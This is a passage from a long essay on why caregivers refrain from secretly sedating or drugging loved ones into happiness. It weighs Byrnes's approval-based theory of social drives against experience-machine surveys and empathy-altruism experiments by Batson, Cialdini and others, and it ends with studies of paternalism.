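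Lobotomy shows how little protection the wish for approval can give. Byrnes lists it among the things that this wish discourages, but many respected doctors once recommended the operation, and Egas Moniz shared a Nobel Prize in 1949 for developing it. A husband who agreed to it for his wife could imagine her doctors approving. While the operation was respectable, the wish for approval would have encouraged him to go ahead, as his sympathy did.

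Byrnes's partial answer is that people don't take all their standards from those around them. In his example, a man who loves wine comes to admire other wine lovers, and then to take pride in being like them, even if none of his friends drink it. Similarly, Byrnes thinks his own dislike of feeling confused led him to take pride in honesty. A nurse who loves talking with patients might in the same way come to admire colleagues who make time for it, and feel ashamed of sedating people on a ward where everyone else does it. Byrnes also says that some people act on their pride even when they expect those they care about most to despise them for it. This would protect only patients whose caregivers happened to enjoy the right things.

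People also have some choice about whose approval they imagine. Byrnes says that the imagined judge can be Jesus or a cartoon character, so it doesn't have to be the person affected by the act. The woman with the sleeping pills could stop picturing her father's reaction and instead picture an exhausted night nurse who would understand. Byrnes expects people to do this kind of thing because they want to escape the pain of disapproval. *Social drives 2* describes people who drop friends who disapprove of their interests, and powerful people who surround themselves with flatterers. People may also come to see a critic as an enemy or as unimportant, so that the criticism no longer hurts.

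A reader of Byrnes's post on human intuitions suggests that the judge in our heads is hard to cheat because we can't edit our own minds. That may be true of deliberate cheating, but the woman can think about the nurse without editing anything, and she may not notice that she has switched.

Another reader objected that if imagined approval drifts from what is good, nothing corrects it. Byrnes replied that he was trying to understand how such pride works, not recommending it as a plan. He added that this pride grows out of the approval people actually receive over a lifetime. That is some reassurance about how a caregiver's standards formed, but it doesn't explain what would correct them later if the caregiver sees few other people.

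An even simpler problem is that people tend to assume others feel as they do. A caregiver who would gladly take the drug may imagine the friend being grateful, which turns the −12 into a positive number. The friend's reaction would normally correct this mistake, but a friend who never learns about the drug can't react, so secrecy removes both the correction and the real disapproval.

### How well supported the theory is

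The circuit is hypothetical. Byrnes says in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that he is less confident of this part of his theory than of the ideas it builds on, and he calls his examples of specific social instincts "oversimplified at best". He guesses that the cells that mark someone as friend or enemy are in the hypothalamus, but doesn't know where. Even if he is wrong about the circuit, the behavioral claim could still be true, because a different mechanism could make people want approval and feel it in imagination.

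The behavioral claim is hard to test, however. A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that people feel guilty about things they are sure nobody will discover, and suggested that guilt might be a direct penalty for breaking a norm, with no imagined audience. Byrnes answered that people can believe nobody will find out and still react as if someone might. He thinks imagined audiences are easy to miss. When someone he respects compliments one of his posts, he gets an urge to reread it, and it took him a long time to realize that he was imagining that person reading along and enjoying it. This is believable, but if people can imagine an audience without noticing, almost any private guilt fits the theory.

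The same reader proposed an experiment on guilt that would vary whether others could discover a misdeed and whether the culprit could make amends. Byrnes considered the example of a child who has broken another child's toy, where a camera may have recorded it and the toy may be beyond repair. He thought the reader's predictions were probably right, but that the results shouldn't convince a skeptic, because he could easily explain the opposite results too. He has similar doubts about most psychological experiments on his theory, and he admits that he could be inventing explanations after the fact. His theory therefore rests mainly on how well it fits brain science and everyday life as a whole, and others can explain much of the evidence from everyday life differently.

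Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes one alternative, which many psychologists and philosophers have helped to develop. On this view, people have mental machinery specifically for norms. It picks up the rules of the society around them, motivates them to comply, and makes them punish those who don't. A caregiver with this machinery could refuse to drug a friend just because it is against the rules, without imagining how anyone would react.

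Hu, another of Byrnes's readers, objects that Byrnes attributes too much to approval. Byrnes had argued that saving up for a car feels good immediately because the saver feels proud. Hu thinks the pleasure may come from making progress toward a goal, and mentions aging parents who took up exercise partly for Hu's approval but also because they had come to think it worthwhile. Visiting a grieving friend could feel good for the same reason. If so, some of the +4 for helping comes from a learned value, and approval contributes less than the table suggests.

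### Telling the two accounts apart

People who care little about approval are a useful test of this argument only if they still feel strong sympathy. Byrnes suggests in a footnote to *Social drives 2* that sociopaths feel both rewards weakly, because their bodies react less to other people and this reaction scales both sympathy and approval. Suppose both weights in the example have the same value, *a*. Drugging then totals −3*a* − 1 and staying away totals −3*a*, so staying away is always better by 1. Helping is the best option only if *a* is above 1/4. Byrnes's theory therefore predicts that someone with very weak social rewards will neglect a grieving friend, and will drug them only for some other reason, such as wanting a quiet house. On his account, the people most likely to drug a friend should be those with strong sympathy who don't much mind what others think, and he believes such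 people exist.

Comparing societies doesn't easily separate the two accounts either. Children who grow up where families routinely sedate their elders would learn both different values and different ideas about what others approve of, so both accounts predict less restraint there. A better comparison would follow nurses who trained where sedation was frowned upon and then moved to a ward where it was routine. If their restraint came from wanting approval, it should weaken as they came to admire their new colleagues, even before they had sedated anyone. If it came from learned values, it should last until they had given some doses and felt the relief.

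| Situation | If caring is a set of learned values | If approval holds sympathy in check |
|---|---|---|
| Acts that nobody will discover | About as much restraint as in public | Less restraint than in public, probably fading if the secret holds |
| Societies that approve of sedation | Newcomers keep their scruples until they have sedated people and felt relief | Newcomers lose their scruples as they come to admire the people around them |
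| People with little concern for approval | Normal restraint, if they care about the person | Those with strong sympathy use the drug, and those with weak sympathy stay away |

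## Surveys on what people want for others besides pleasure

Caregivers may refrain from drugging the people they love because they never wanted only pleasure for them, which is a simpler explanation than learned values or a wish for approval. A mother who wants her son to have friends doesn't get what she wants if he only believes he has them. If most people think this way, they should say so when asked what they want for others.

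### Wanting things for someone's sake

In *Welfare and Rational Care*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall (2002) defines what is good for a person as what one ought to want for them insofar as one cares about them. Most people would probably say instead that caring about someone means wanting what is good for them, and that facts about the person determine what is good.

Darwall replies with the example of a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two friends may agree on all the facts, including how happy he is, and still disagree about whether the belief is good for him. Darwall thinks their disagreement can only be about whether someone who cared about the novelist should want him to have that belief.

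This definition doesn't rule out drugging anyone. Hedonists about well-being think that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life good for the person who lives it. They could accept Darwall's definition and conclude that pleasure is all we should want for those we care about. Darwall wants more than pleasure for his children. He hopes their lives will seem valuable to them because they are in touch with things that really have worth, such as music or the people they look after. He allows that feeling their lives are valuable might do them some good even without that contact, but thinks the two together do far more.

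Darwall also distinguishes care from respect. A toddler's refusal to eat broccoli may matter to his parents only as a sign that eating it will upset him. Once he is a competent adult, his refusals matter in themselves, even when the food is healthy. A caregiver could therefore believe that a drug would be good for a grieving friend and still not give it to them, because the decision belongs to the friend.

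### Nozick's machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. Its user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and feels as if they are writing a great novel or making a friend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes a version from 1989 in which the user connects for life and forgets connecting. Other people can have machines too, so nobody has to stay disconnected to help others.

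Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, sets out the argument against hedonism in two premises: if hedonism is true, connecting to the machine would be best for a person, and connecting would not be best for a person. He suggests checking the second premise by asking directly whether connecting would be best for ourselves, a loved one or a stranger. He adds that the machine would still not seem best for someone whom another person had secretly connected while they slept. This resembles a caregiver slipping a drug into a friend's tea.

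In August 2012 the philosopher Dan Weijers gave first-year marketing and philosophy students several versions of Nozick's experience machine story. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) reports that 66 of the 79 students given Nozick's 1974 version, or 84%, preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused the machine had rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had asked readers to set that aside.

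### Reality, or the life people already have

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. Only 3 of 24 chose to leave when told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, compared with half when told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. He told another group only that real life would be nothing like the life they knew, and 59% chose to stay in the machine.

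De Brigard attributes these answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers's *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013) illustrates the bias with an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar and then offered a swap. Only about 10% accepted, although around half would be expected to prefer the other gift. Cova and colleagues replicated the main finding of De Brigard's study in 2018. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard suggests that risk aversion may also influence the answers, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

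Leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone you know. The philosopher Basil Smith argues that De Brigard's results could come from a sensible wish to keep existing relationships. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, surveyed online workers in the United States to test how much relationships matter. Of 140 people who considered entering a machine, 42% thought they should accept. For another 101, the scenario added that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and would never be in contact again, and 68% thought they should accept. People therefore seem to value reality in large part for the particular people in it.

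Philosophers argue about status quo bias because it might undermine the case against hedonism. For caregivers, the bias matters because it would make them reluctant to drug someone, even if that reluctance is irrational. But it would protect only people who are not yet on the drug. If a woman has been cheerful and vague on a sedative for years, the same bias would make her family slow to take her off it.

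The wish to keep relationships gives even less protection, because a drugged person can still spend time with friends. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% accepted the machine and 53% the pill. The pill is a poor test of Nozick's argument, according to the encyclopedia, because someone who takes it still perceives the real world and only feels better about it than the facts warrant.

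That makes the pill a better comparison for secret drugging than the tank. A widow on a strong enough antidepressant still knows that her husband is dead. If people want for others roughly what they want for themselves, about half would not object to the pill's effects, though they might still object to giving it to her secretly.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to reduce status quo bias by asking about someone else. In his story, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must choose one for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. Weijers told the students to ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society, and asked what would be the best thing for Boris to do for himself.

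Slightly more than half of the students (54.5%) chose the machine. Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) gives the number of students who answered as 82, but Weijers's own notes give 77. The smaller number is almost certainly right, because 42 out of 77 is 54.5% and no whole number out of 82 gives that percentage. With so few people, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the true figure could easily be below half.

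In a larger round in 2011, a clearer majority of students (75 of 124, or 60%) chose the machine for Boris. Weijers had told them that people in the machine still made their own decisions, whereas in 2012 he said that it only felt as if they did. In 2011 he also gave 93 students a version without Boris's divided past, and 45 of them (48%) chose the machine. That 12-point gap is about what one would expect from status quo bias, but it narrowly misses statistical significance.

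About half the students thought a stranger should enter the machine if it would give him a much more enjoyable life, even though nothing he enjoyed there would be real. These results count against the idea that people refrain from drugging others because they think artificial pleasure does nobody much good.

Rowland objected that Weijers had made the machine life far more pleasant, so people who valued both reality and pleasure might have chosen the machine for the extra pleasure. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 online workers. Of these, 73 (90%) chose reality for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

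The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it a serious mistake that Rowland didn't let people say the two lives were equally good, the answer a hedonist would want to give. But Rowland did ask people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. People with no preference should also have split about evenly between the two boxes, and these respondents didn't. The missing option is a flaw, but it probably didn't change the result much.

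A harder problem is that Boris gives up nothing by living in reality in this version, so even someone who thinks reality probably doesn't matter should choose it for him, in case it does. Rowland's survey therefore shows that most people give reality some weight in a stranger's life, but not how much.

Rowland thinks many people believe that contact with reality is good for a person in itself, but that a large enough gain in pleasure is worth more. This view fits both results. It also fits the responses of De Brigard's students, who were much more willing to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

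The maximizer in the example of the grieving friend scored secret drugging at 8 and talking at −1. Suppose the caregiver also wants the friend's feelings to be a response to her real life, which the drug would prevent, and gives this a value of *r*. Drugging then totals 8 − *r*, so the caregiver talks to the friend only if *r* is above 9. Most of Rowland's respondents had an *r* above zero, but for about half of Weijers's students, *r* was smaller than the extra pleasure the machine offered. A caregiver who wants more than pleasure for someone may still drug them if the drug works very well.

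| Survey | Choice | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, Nozick's version | For oneself, starting in reality | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard, prison | For oneself, starting in the machine | 24 | 88% |
| De Brigard, Monaco | For oneself, starting in the machine | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, Boris | For a stranger, with the machine much more pleasant | 77 | 55% |
| Rowland, Boris | For a stranger, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
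| Weijers, 2018 | For oneself, with family and friends in reality | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | For oneself, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 | 68% |

### Choosing for someone close

People are more willing to choose the experience machine for a stranger than for themselves. Weijers put the difference at 12 percentage points when summarizing his 2011 and 2012 surveys. He chose a stranger for his main test partly on the idea that people judge more rationally when they are more detached from the person concerned. On this view, if people are especially reluctant to see a sister or an old friend go into the machine, attachment is biasing them.

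Weijers also wrote versions about a cousin and a friend, but they are a weak test of how closeness affects answers. The cousin is still called Boris, and few students have a cousin by that name, so most would have imagined a stranger as their cousin. The friend has no name, so students could think of a real friend, but some might picture a best friend and others someone they know from a seminar.

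Reluctance on behalf of someone close could also be part of caring about them. Detachment removes concern along with bias. A student with no interest in Boris can simply count his enjoyable hours. His brother might think of the boat Boris has been building for six years and feel that a perfect imaginary one would be a poor substitute. If Darwall is right that a person's good is what someone who cares about them should want for them, the brother may be a better judge of Boris's good than the student.

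Darwall's account doesn't justify everything people feel for those close to them, though. He describes sympathy as the perspective of anyone who cared about the person, but a mother who refuses the machine for her daughter because she would miss her is thinking about her own loss. Closeness could make people both wiser about what someone needs and more selfish about keeping them, and a survey that measures only their reluctance can't separate these effects.

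Better surveys could test whether people are reluctant to put a friend in an experience machine because they want more than pleasure for the friend or for some other reason. One survey could tell respondents that the friend is emigrating and that they will never be in touch again, whether or not the friend goes into the machine. Reluctance that came from not wanting to lose the friend should then mostly disappear, while concern for the friend's life should remain. Another survey could describe a friend who has always lived in a machine. People who prefer to keep things as they are would probably leave the friend there, but people who want more than pleasure for those they love would probably want the friend out, and more strongly than they would for a stranger.

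Researchers could also recruit pairs of friends and ask each privately what they would want for themselves and for the other. If close friends matched each other's wishes better than strangers did, that would suggest closeness gives people insight into what is good for each other. If people were more reluctant on a friend's behalf than the friend was, closeness would seem more like a source of bias. But what someone wants for themselves isn't always a guide to their good. Darwall points out that depressed people may know what would be good for them and not care, because they think they aren't worth caring for.

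In Weijers's 2018 survey, people who had felt depressed more of the time in the past week were more willing to go into the machine. Weijers tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so this result could be due to chance. If it isn't, the people caregivers most want to cheer up may also be the most likely to accept artificial happiness, and a caregiver who refuses it on their behalf would be overruling them.

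### What parents wish for their children

When researchers ask about children instead of machines, people put happiness near the top. Diener and Lucas (2004), in *Adults' Desires for Children's Emotions Across 48 Countries*, surveyed 10,175 college students about the emotions they wanted their children to have. Students across countries wanted high levels of happiness and fearlessness, but they differed more on whether children should suppress anger. Many of them presumably had no children yet, so their answers show an ideal more than the wishes of people raising young children.

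Surveys of actual parents support the same conclusion, but less strongly. In 2015 the polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed parents in 16 countries and territories for the bank HSBC. Statista's *Goals parents hold most important for their children by country in 2015* reports that on average 64% put being "happy in life" among their top three goals for their children, and 86% did in France. If parents had only the five goals Statista shows to rank, the average goal would reach the top three for 60% of them, so 64% would be only slightly above average.

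Firstpost's *Successful career over happiness* reports that Indian parents in the same survey ranked a successful career above happiness, and that 72% of Chinese parents prioritized health. The Times Kuwait's *Mental health of kids a priority for parents* describes a Pew Research Center survey of more than 3,700 American parents, who cared more about their children's mental health, finances and job satisfaction than about whether the children married or went to college.

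A parent who ticks "happy in life" on a survey probably means more than a pleasant state, however caused. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes evidence that ordinary people's idea of happiness is partly a moral judgment about how someone lives. A father who wants his daughter to be happy may be imagining a good marriage and work she is proud of, without having considered whether he would accept the feeling alone. Parents who choose career or health may want these mainly as ways for a child to feel well later, so those answers don't show that parents want something besides pleasure. To find that out, a survey would have to ask parents whether they would accept the feeling for their child without the marriage or the work.

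People also give inconsistent answers when the question is abstract. Weijers has asked people without philosophical training whether an event can make their life worse if they never experience its effects. He finds that they answer confidently but often contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind their back that never affects them. A secret drug raises the same difficulty because the person may never experience the deception as a harm.

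### From answers to behavior

Smith objects to all experience machine surveys because someone filling in a form can't feel what a person facing the real choice would feel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may be an advantage, since calm people are more likely to judge well about what is valuable. That is a fair defense for testing whether hedonism is true, but it doesn't help predict whether a daughter will give her father sleeping pills at three in the morning when he has been shouting since midnight.

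The students were also judging what someone else should choose, and had no power to choose for him. In the friend version, Weijers specified that "you would never actually tell him your opinion". A student who thinks the machine would be best for a friend may still be horrified at the idea of connecting him while he sleeps. The half who chose the machine for Boris may therefore be as restrained as anyone else, but if so, the reason is respect for his choice or one of the other motives, not a belief that the pleasure would be bad for him.

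Respect for someone's choice gives the least protection to people whose competence is in doubt, such as small children and confused parents. Their caregivers have to rely mostly on judging what is good for them, and in the surveys, people were most willing to trade reality for pleasure when making that kind of judgment.

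## Experiments on what empathic helpers aim at and when they overrule people

Students who choose a machine for Boris give up nothing themselves, and their choice has no effect. Psychologists and economists have also run experiments in which people could act on someone else's behalf, or believed they could, and sometimes had to give something up to do so.

A caregiver who sits up with a grieving friend may want the friend to suffer less, or may only want to stop being upset by the friend's suffering. Going home or secretly sedating the friend would serve the second aim just as well.

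### Taking someone else's electric shocks

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson spent much of his career testing whether empathic concern makes people want to help others for the others' sake. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, use an office story to explain how to tell what someone is after. Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive one morning to her well-off colleague Frank. He wonders whether she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert. After lunch she finds that her father has sent her two tickets. If she then invites John instead of Frank, Frank can infer that she was attentive because she wanted to go to the concert, since she no longer needs him to get there.

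Batson's best-known experiment, from 1981, similarly gave people a way to end their own distress without ending the other person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes how each student watched what they took to be live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while doing a task. The video was a recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. After the second trial, she said a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to even mild shocks. The experimenter then asked the student watching to take her place.

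Some students had to watch eight more trials if they refused, while others could leave at once. Batson also varied how much the students felt for Elaine by showing them a questionnaire in which her values and interests were either very similar to their own or very different. The table shows the share who agreed to take the shocks.

| | Could leave at once | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (less empathy) | 18% | 64% |
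| Elaine seemed similar (more empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Most of the students who felt less for Elaine helped if they would otherwise have had to watch, but few did if they could leave. We would expect this from people who wanted to stop being upset. Most of the students who felt more for her helped whether or not they could leave. Their helping rates in the two conditions, 91% and 82%, differ by one person, since each group had only 11 students.

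Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern in four more experiments but not in a sixth, where they described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful". In that experiment, even people who felt for the victim helped less when they could easily leave. Sincere concern can still give way when helping is hard enough, and a daughter who hasn't slept properly for three weeks is enduring far more than a few mild shocks.

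People who feel strongly for Elaine may help her because they expect the memory of her to bother them even after they leave the room. In 2009, Stocks and colleagues tested this by varying how easily participants expected to put the person in need out of their minds. Those who felt more empathy helped more even when they expected to forget easily.

A caregiver who lives with the patient can't easily leave, which puts them in the right-hand column of the table, where people who want relief and people who feel concern behave much alike. A sedative changes this by letting the caregiver escape the distress without leaving. Batson's results suggest that a caregiver who is mainly upset would be tempted to use it, while one who is mainly concerned would first ask whether it helped the patient.

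### Guilt and praise

Byrnes would suspect that empathic people help partly to gain approval. Batson's group tested this in 1986 with two notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student from another state. They asked some students to read the notes objectively and others to imagine how Janet felt, a standard way of raising empathy. The students could then offer to spend time with her. Some knew that Janet and the experimenter would learn of a refusal. The rest answered in a sealed envelope and believed that nobody who knew about Janet's loneliness would find out. In both conditions, students who had imagined her feelings offered more time than those who had read the notes objectively.

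Fear of real observers therefore can't explain the extra help. But Byrnes's theory relies on imagined observers, and a sealed envelope doesn't stop people from imagining them. To reduce guilt as well, Batson's group gave people good excuses for not helping.

In one study, students received a form on which they could pledge time to help a young woman and see how seven others had responded. Students with little empathy were less likely to pledge if five of the seven had refused than if only two had, while students with more empathy pledged at a high rate either way. In another study, volunteers could take shocks in someone else's place only if they passed a qualifying test. Someone who wanted only a clear conscience could volunteer and then fail on purpose, and nobody would blame them if the test was very hard. When people heard that most students failed the test, those with little empathy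 did worse on it, but those with more empathy did better.

A third study examined what people were thinking about as they decided whether to help someone. Participants heard about a young woman who had lost both parents and was struggling to keep her younger brother and sister. While deciding whether to help her, they named the ink colors of words, which takes longer when a word relates to something on a person's mind. Among those with more empathy, the ones who helped were slower on words such as "loss" and "adopt", but not on "proud" and "praise" or on "guilt" and "shame".

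This last result is a problem for Byrnes, who thinks people often imagine an audience without noticing it. The color test doesn't depend on people noticing their own thoughts, so an imagined audience that influenced the decision should have affected the results. But the test is one small laboratory task, and it concerns why people help. Byrnes relies on approval most heavily to explain why people don't use the drug, and none of these experiments involved a drug.

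### Cheering oneself up

The psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed in 1987 that feeling for a suffering person makes us sad and that we help because helping lifts our mood. If he is right, people who expect something else to cheer them up shouldn't need to help. Schaller and Cialdini told some participants to expect a pleasant experience whether or not they helped, and found what they admitted was weak support for the theory. Batson's group ran two similar experiments and found that people with more empathy still helped more. Batson and Shaw conclude that Cialdini's explanation is probably wrong, "but of course we may be the ones who are wrong".

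In 1989, Smith, Keating and Stotland made another proposal, that people help to share the other person's joy when things improve. This motive is close to that of the maximizer in the example of the grieving friend. On this view, a helper who will never learn the result has no reason to help. They told some participants that they would hear how their help had turned out and others that they would not. People with more empathy helped more in both groups, which counts against the proposal. But a check suggested that the instructions for raising empathy had not worked, so they regrouped participants by how much more empathy than distress they reported. In that analysis, empathy made no difference to helping among people who expected no news.

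Batson's group then introduced participants to someone in need and told them that experts put the person's chance of substantial improvement at 20%, 50% or 80%. Participants could choose to hear from that person again later or to hear from someone new. People who want to share in another's joy should be more likely to choose the same person when the odds are better. Participants with more empathy were more likely to choose the same person, but better odds did not increase their interest. There was weak evidence that better odds did increase interest among participants with less empathy.

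An agent that only wanted to maximize the happiness it saw in others would behave like the second group, because it would gain little from listening to someone who was probably still miserable. The people with more empathy were willing to listen even without expecting good news. Curiosity could explain some of this, and listening to one more interview is a small commitment compared with months of visits. Even so, this is the most direct evidence in these experiments that feeling for someone is more than wanting to see them happy.

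Another of Batson's results fits altruism and shared joy equally well. He led people to expect that they could save someone from shocks without any sacrifice, then told some of them that the shocks had been cancelled by chance. Those with more empathy were as pleased as if they had prevented the shocks themselves, so they apparently weren't seeking credit. But someone trying to maximize perceived mood would be just as pleased, because it makes no difference to that goal who improves the mood.

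### Treating the other person as part of oneself

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) later offered a different explanation in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*. They argue that people who feel close to someone come to see part of themselves in that person, so by helping them they partly help themselves. They call this feeling oneness. They measured it by asking people to choose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to rate how far they would use "we" to describe the relationship.

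In their first study, 90 students each thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and imagined that this person had just lost their apartment. The students then chose how much help they would give, from nothing to letting the person live with them rent-free. Other students had rated how much each option would demand of the helper. The help column uses those ratings, which run from 0 to 8.3. The other two columns use a scale from 1 to 7.

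| Person who lost the apartment | Help offered | Empathic concern | Oneness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near stranger | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Acquaintance | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Good friend | 6.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Close relative | 6.9 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The students offered much more help to friends than to acquaintances, although they reported no more concern for friends. Once Cialdini's group took oneness into account, concern no longer predicted how much help people offered. Two further studies gave the same result for needs that ranged from finding a telephone to raising a dead friend's children.

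*Is Empathy-Induced Helping Due to Self-Other Merging* (Batson and colleagues, 1997) replied with two experiments about a young woman who attended either the participants' own university or a rival one. Imagining her feelings led people to help more, whichever university she attended, and none of three measures of merging explained the increase. *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?* (Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues, 1997) answered that Batson had not measured the alternatives properly, and that empathy leads at best to superficial help.

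Batson's method is stronger because he varied empathy directly, while Cialdini had students rate their own feelings about an imaginary eviction. The circles and the word "we" also seem to measure how close a relationship is. People might help friends more because of duty, habit or years of favors, and any of these would show up as oneness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that oneness would make helping selfish only if people believed they literally were the person they helped, and nobody in these studies seems to have believed that. But Cialdini, unlike Batson, asked about friends and relatives, and his results suggest that tender feelings explain only part of what people do for those close to them.

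Shard theory explains why people refuse to wirehead themselves better than it explains why they don't wirehead others. If caregivers do treat loved ones as part of themselves, that would fill the gap, because a woman who would refuse a pleasure electrode for herself would refuse it for her sister too. It would also mean that a man who would happily take a mood-lifting pill might see little wrong with giving one to his brother.

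### Where the dispute stands

Batson concluded that he had ruled out every known selfish explanation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his findings "not conclusive". For example, many people believe that God sees what they do, so to them a sealed envelope doesn't make a choice secret. People might also help out of habit or because a norm requires it, and neither motive would be selfish or altruistic. Cialdini's group objected that Batson excluded selfish motives one at a time, each in a different situation, so a motive excluded in one experiment could still influence people in another.

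The basic link between empathy and helping has held up better than many findings in psychology. In 2018, McAuliffe and colleagues tested the link with 680 people recruited online, using a plan published in advance, and found clear support for it.

People also disagree about what to call a concern that began with reward. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz count a wish for another's good as altruistic even if the person acquired it because they were rewarded for it, but they call this altruism "non-classical" to distinguish it from altruism with less selfish origins. A concern for others learned the way shard theory describes would be non-classical. The origin of the concern makes little difference to the grieving friend, who needs a caregiver who won't accept a substitute.

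Batson's participants turned down several alternatives to helping Elaine, including leaving, a good excuse and an easy way to fail. But he never offered them a pill that would make her enjoy the shocks. Helping her served both her comfort and her wider good, so his experiments don't show which of the two the participants wanted.

### Withholding hints

In *Empathy and Helping*, Sibicky, Schroeder and Dovidio (1995) had 84 participants encounter a distressed person who was asking for hints on an anagram task. Half of the participants learned that too many hints could harm the person in the long run, and the rest heard nothing about later effects. As in Batson's experiments, some participants tried to imagine the person's feelings and others only observed.

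The warning made no difference to how many hints the observers gave, but those who had imagined the person's feelings gave fewer hints if they had heard it.

Here the people who had thought hardest about the person's distress did less to relieve it immediately when they had reason to think that relief would do harm. An agent that maximized the mood it could see would instead give more hints the more weight it put on the person's feelings, because a hint calms the person now, while the harm comes later and out of sight.

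However, the result doesn't rule out a maximizer that takes a longer view. Suppose a hint brings relief worth *b* now and does harm worth *c* later, and the helper gives the later harm a weight of *d*. The helper gives the hint if *b* is greater than *dc*. The observers behaved as if *d* were close to 0, while the participants who imagined the person's feelings behaved as if it were larger. But if a drug had no bad effects, *c* would be 0 and even a helper with a very high *d* would use it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that empathy makes people avoid giving others harmful pleasures, but it doesn't show whether they would object to a harmless pleasure that was artificial.

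The person had also asked for the hints, so participants who held some back put their own judgment of that person's interests ahead of a direct request. This is a mild case of paternalism, which most teachers practice every day and few of us would call wrong. The participants who did it were the ones who had tried hardest to imagine what the other person felt.

### Choosing frightening music

People may even make someone feel worse for that person's benefit. López-Pérez, Howells and Gummerum (2017), in *Cruel to be Kind*, falsely told 140 adults that each had a partner in the study. Each participant read a handwritten note in which the partner described a recent breakup and feeling upset and helpless. They asked half of the participants to imagine how the partner felt and the other half to stay detached.

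Participants then played one of two video games, in which they had to either kill as many enemies as possible or escape from zombies. The better each player did, the more raffle tickets they would earn for a £50 prize. Before the partner's turn, participants rated how much they wanted the partner to hear pieces of music and read descriptions of the game that could produce anger, fear or a neutral mood. The experimenters pointed out that improving the partner's performance could reduce the participant's own chance of winning the prize.

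Participants who had imagined the partner's feelings wanted the partner to be angry in the shooting game and afraid in the escape game. They rated the useful emotion about 3 points higher than a neutral mood on a scale from 1 to 7. The detached participants had no clear preference.

Someone trying to maximize the partner's visible happiness would have chosen the neutral music, which was the least unpleasant option. The partner was already miserable about a breakup, and these participants responded by choosing music that would frighten the partner, even though this somewhat reduced their own chance of winning.

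López-Pérez and her colleagues see this as altruism aimed at the other person's long-term well-being, which is a generous description, since the partner stood only to win a raffle. The detached participants may also have given the partner's game little thought. They rated fear's usefulness for escaping from zombies at only 3.1 out of 7, while the others rated it at 6.1. The instruction to imagine the partner's feelings raised empathic concern by less than a point, from 3.7 to 4.5, so it may have worked mainly by getting people to think about what the partner needed. López-Pérez and her colleagues tested this and found that beliefs about usefulness did not explain the choice of music. But in the escape game, the preference for fear did not clearly explain that choice either.

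Participants also had no option to make the partner happy, so we don't know whether they would have preferred the partner to be cheerful and lose or frightened and win.

The participants' method counts as manipulation in the sense used here, because the music was meant to change the partner's feelings without giving the partner anything to evaluate. It was gentle, since the partner could supposedly hear the music and knew that someone else would make choices for them in the game. But nobody asked whether the partner wanted to be afraid, and the participants who had imagined the partner's feelings were the most eager to cause fear. People who tell kind lies also decide what someone else should feel, though they try to produce pleasant feelings instead of fear.

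So wanting to do someone good doesn't by itself rule out secretly changing their feelings. A caregiver who thinks grief is good for a widow may let her cry, while another who thinks a month of calm would get her back to work may give her pills. They may care about her equally and differ only in what they believe would help.

### Restricting what other people can choose

Economists have studied this kind of judgment by letting one person decide which options another will have. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021), "choice architects" decided which payments would be available to "choosers". The choosers picked between payments that arrived at different times, typically a smaller one sooner or a larger one later.

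Choice architects often removed the impatient options, even though they could have given advice instead. They believed that this would make the choosers better off. Those who restricted choices in the laboratory were also more likely to support real paternalistic policies.

People could do this for two different reasons. For example, a chooser might be offered €20 today or €30 in a month (these amounts are invented). Anna always takes the €20 and regrets it, so she removes it from other people's options to save them from her own weakness. The economists call this projecting one's mistakes. Ben waits for the €30 without much trouble and thinks that sensible people wait, so he removes the €20 to make others live as he thinks they should, which is called projecting one's ideals.

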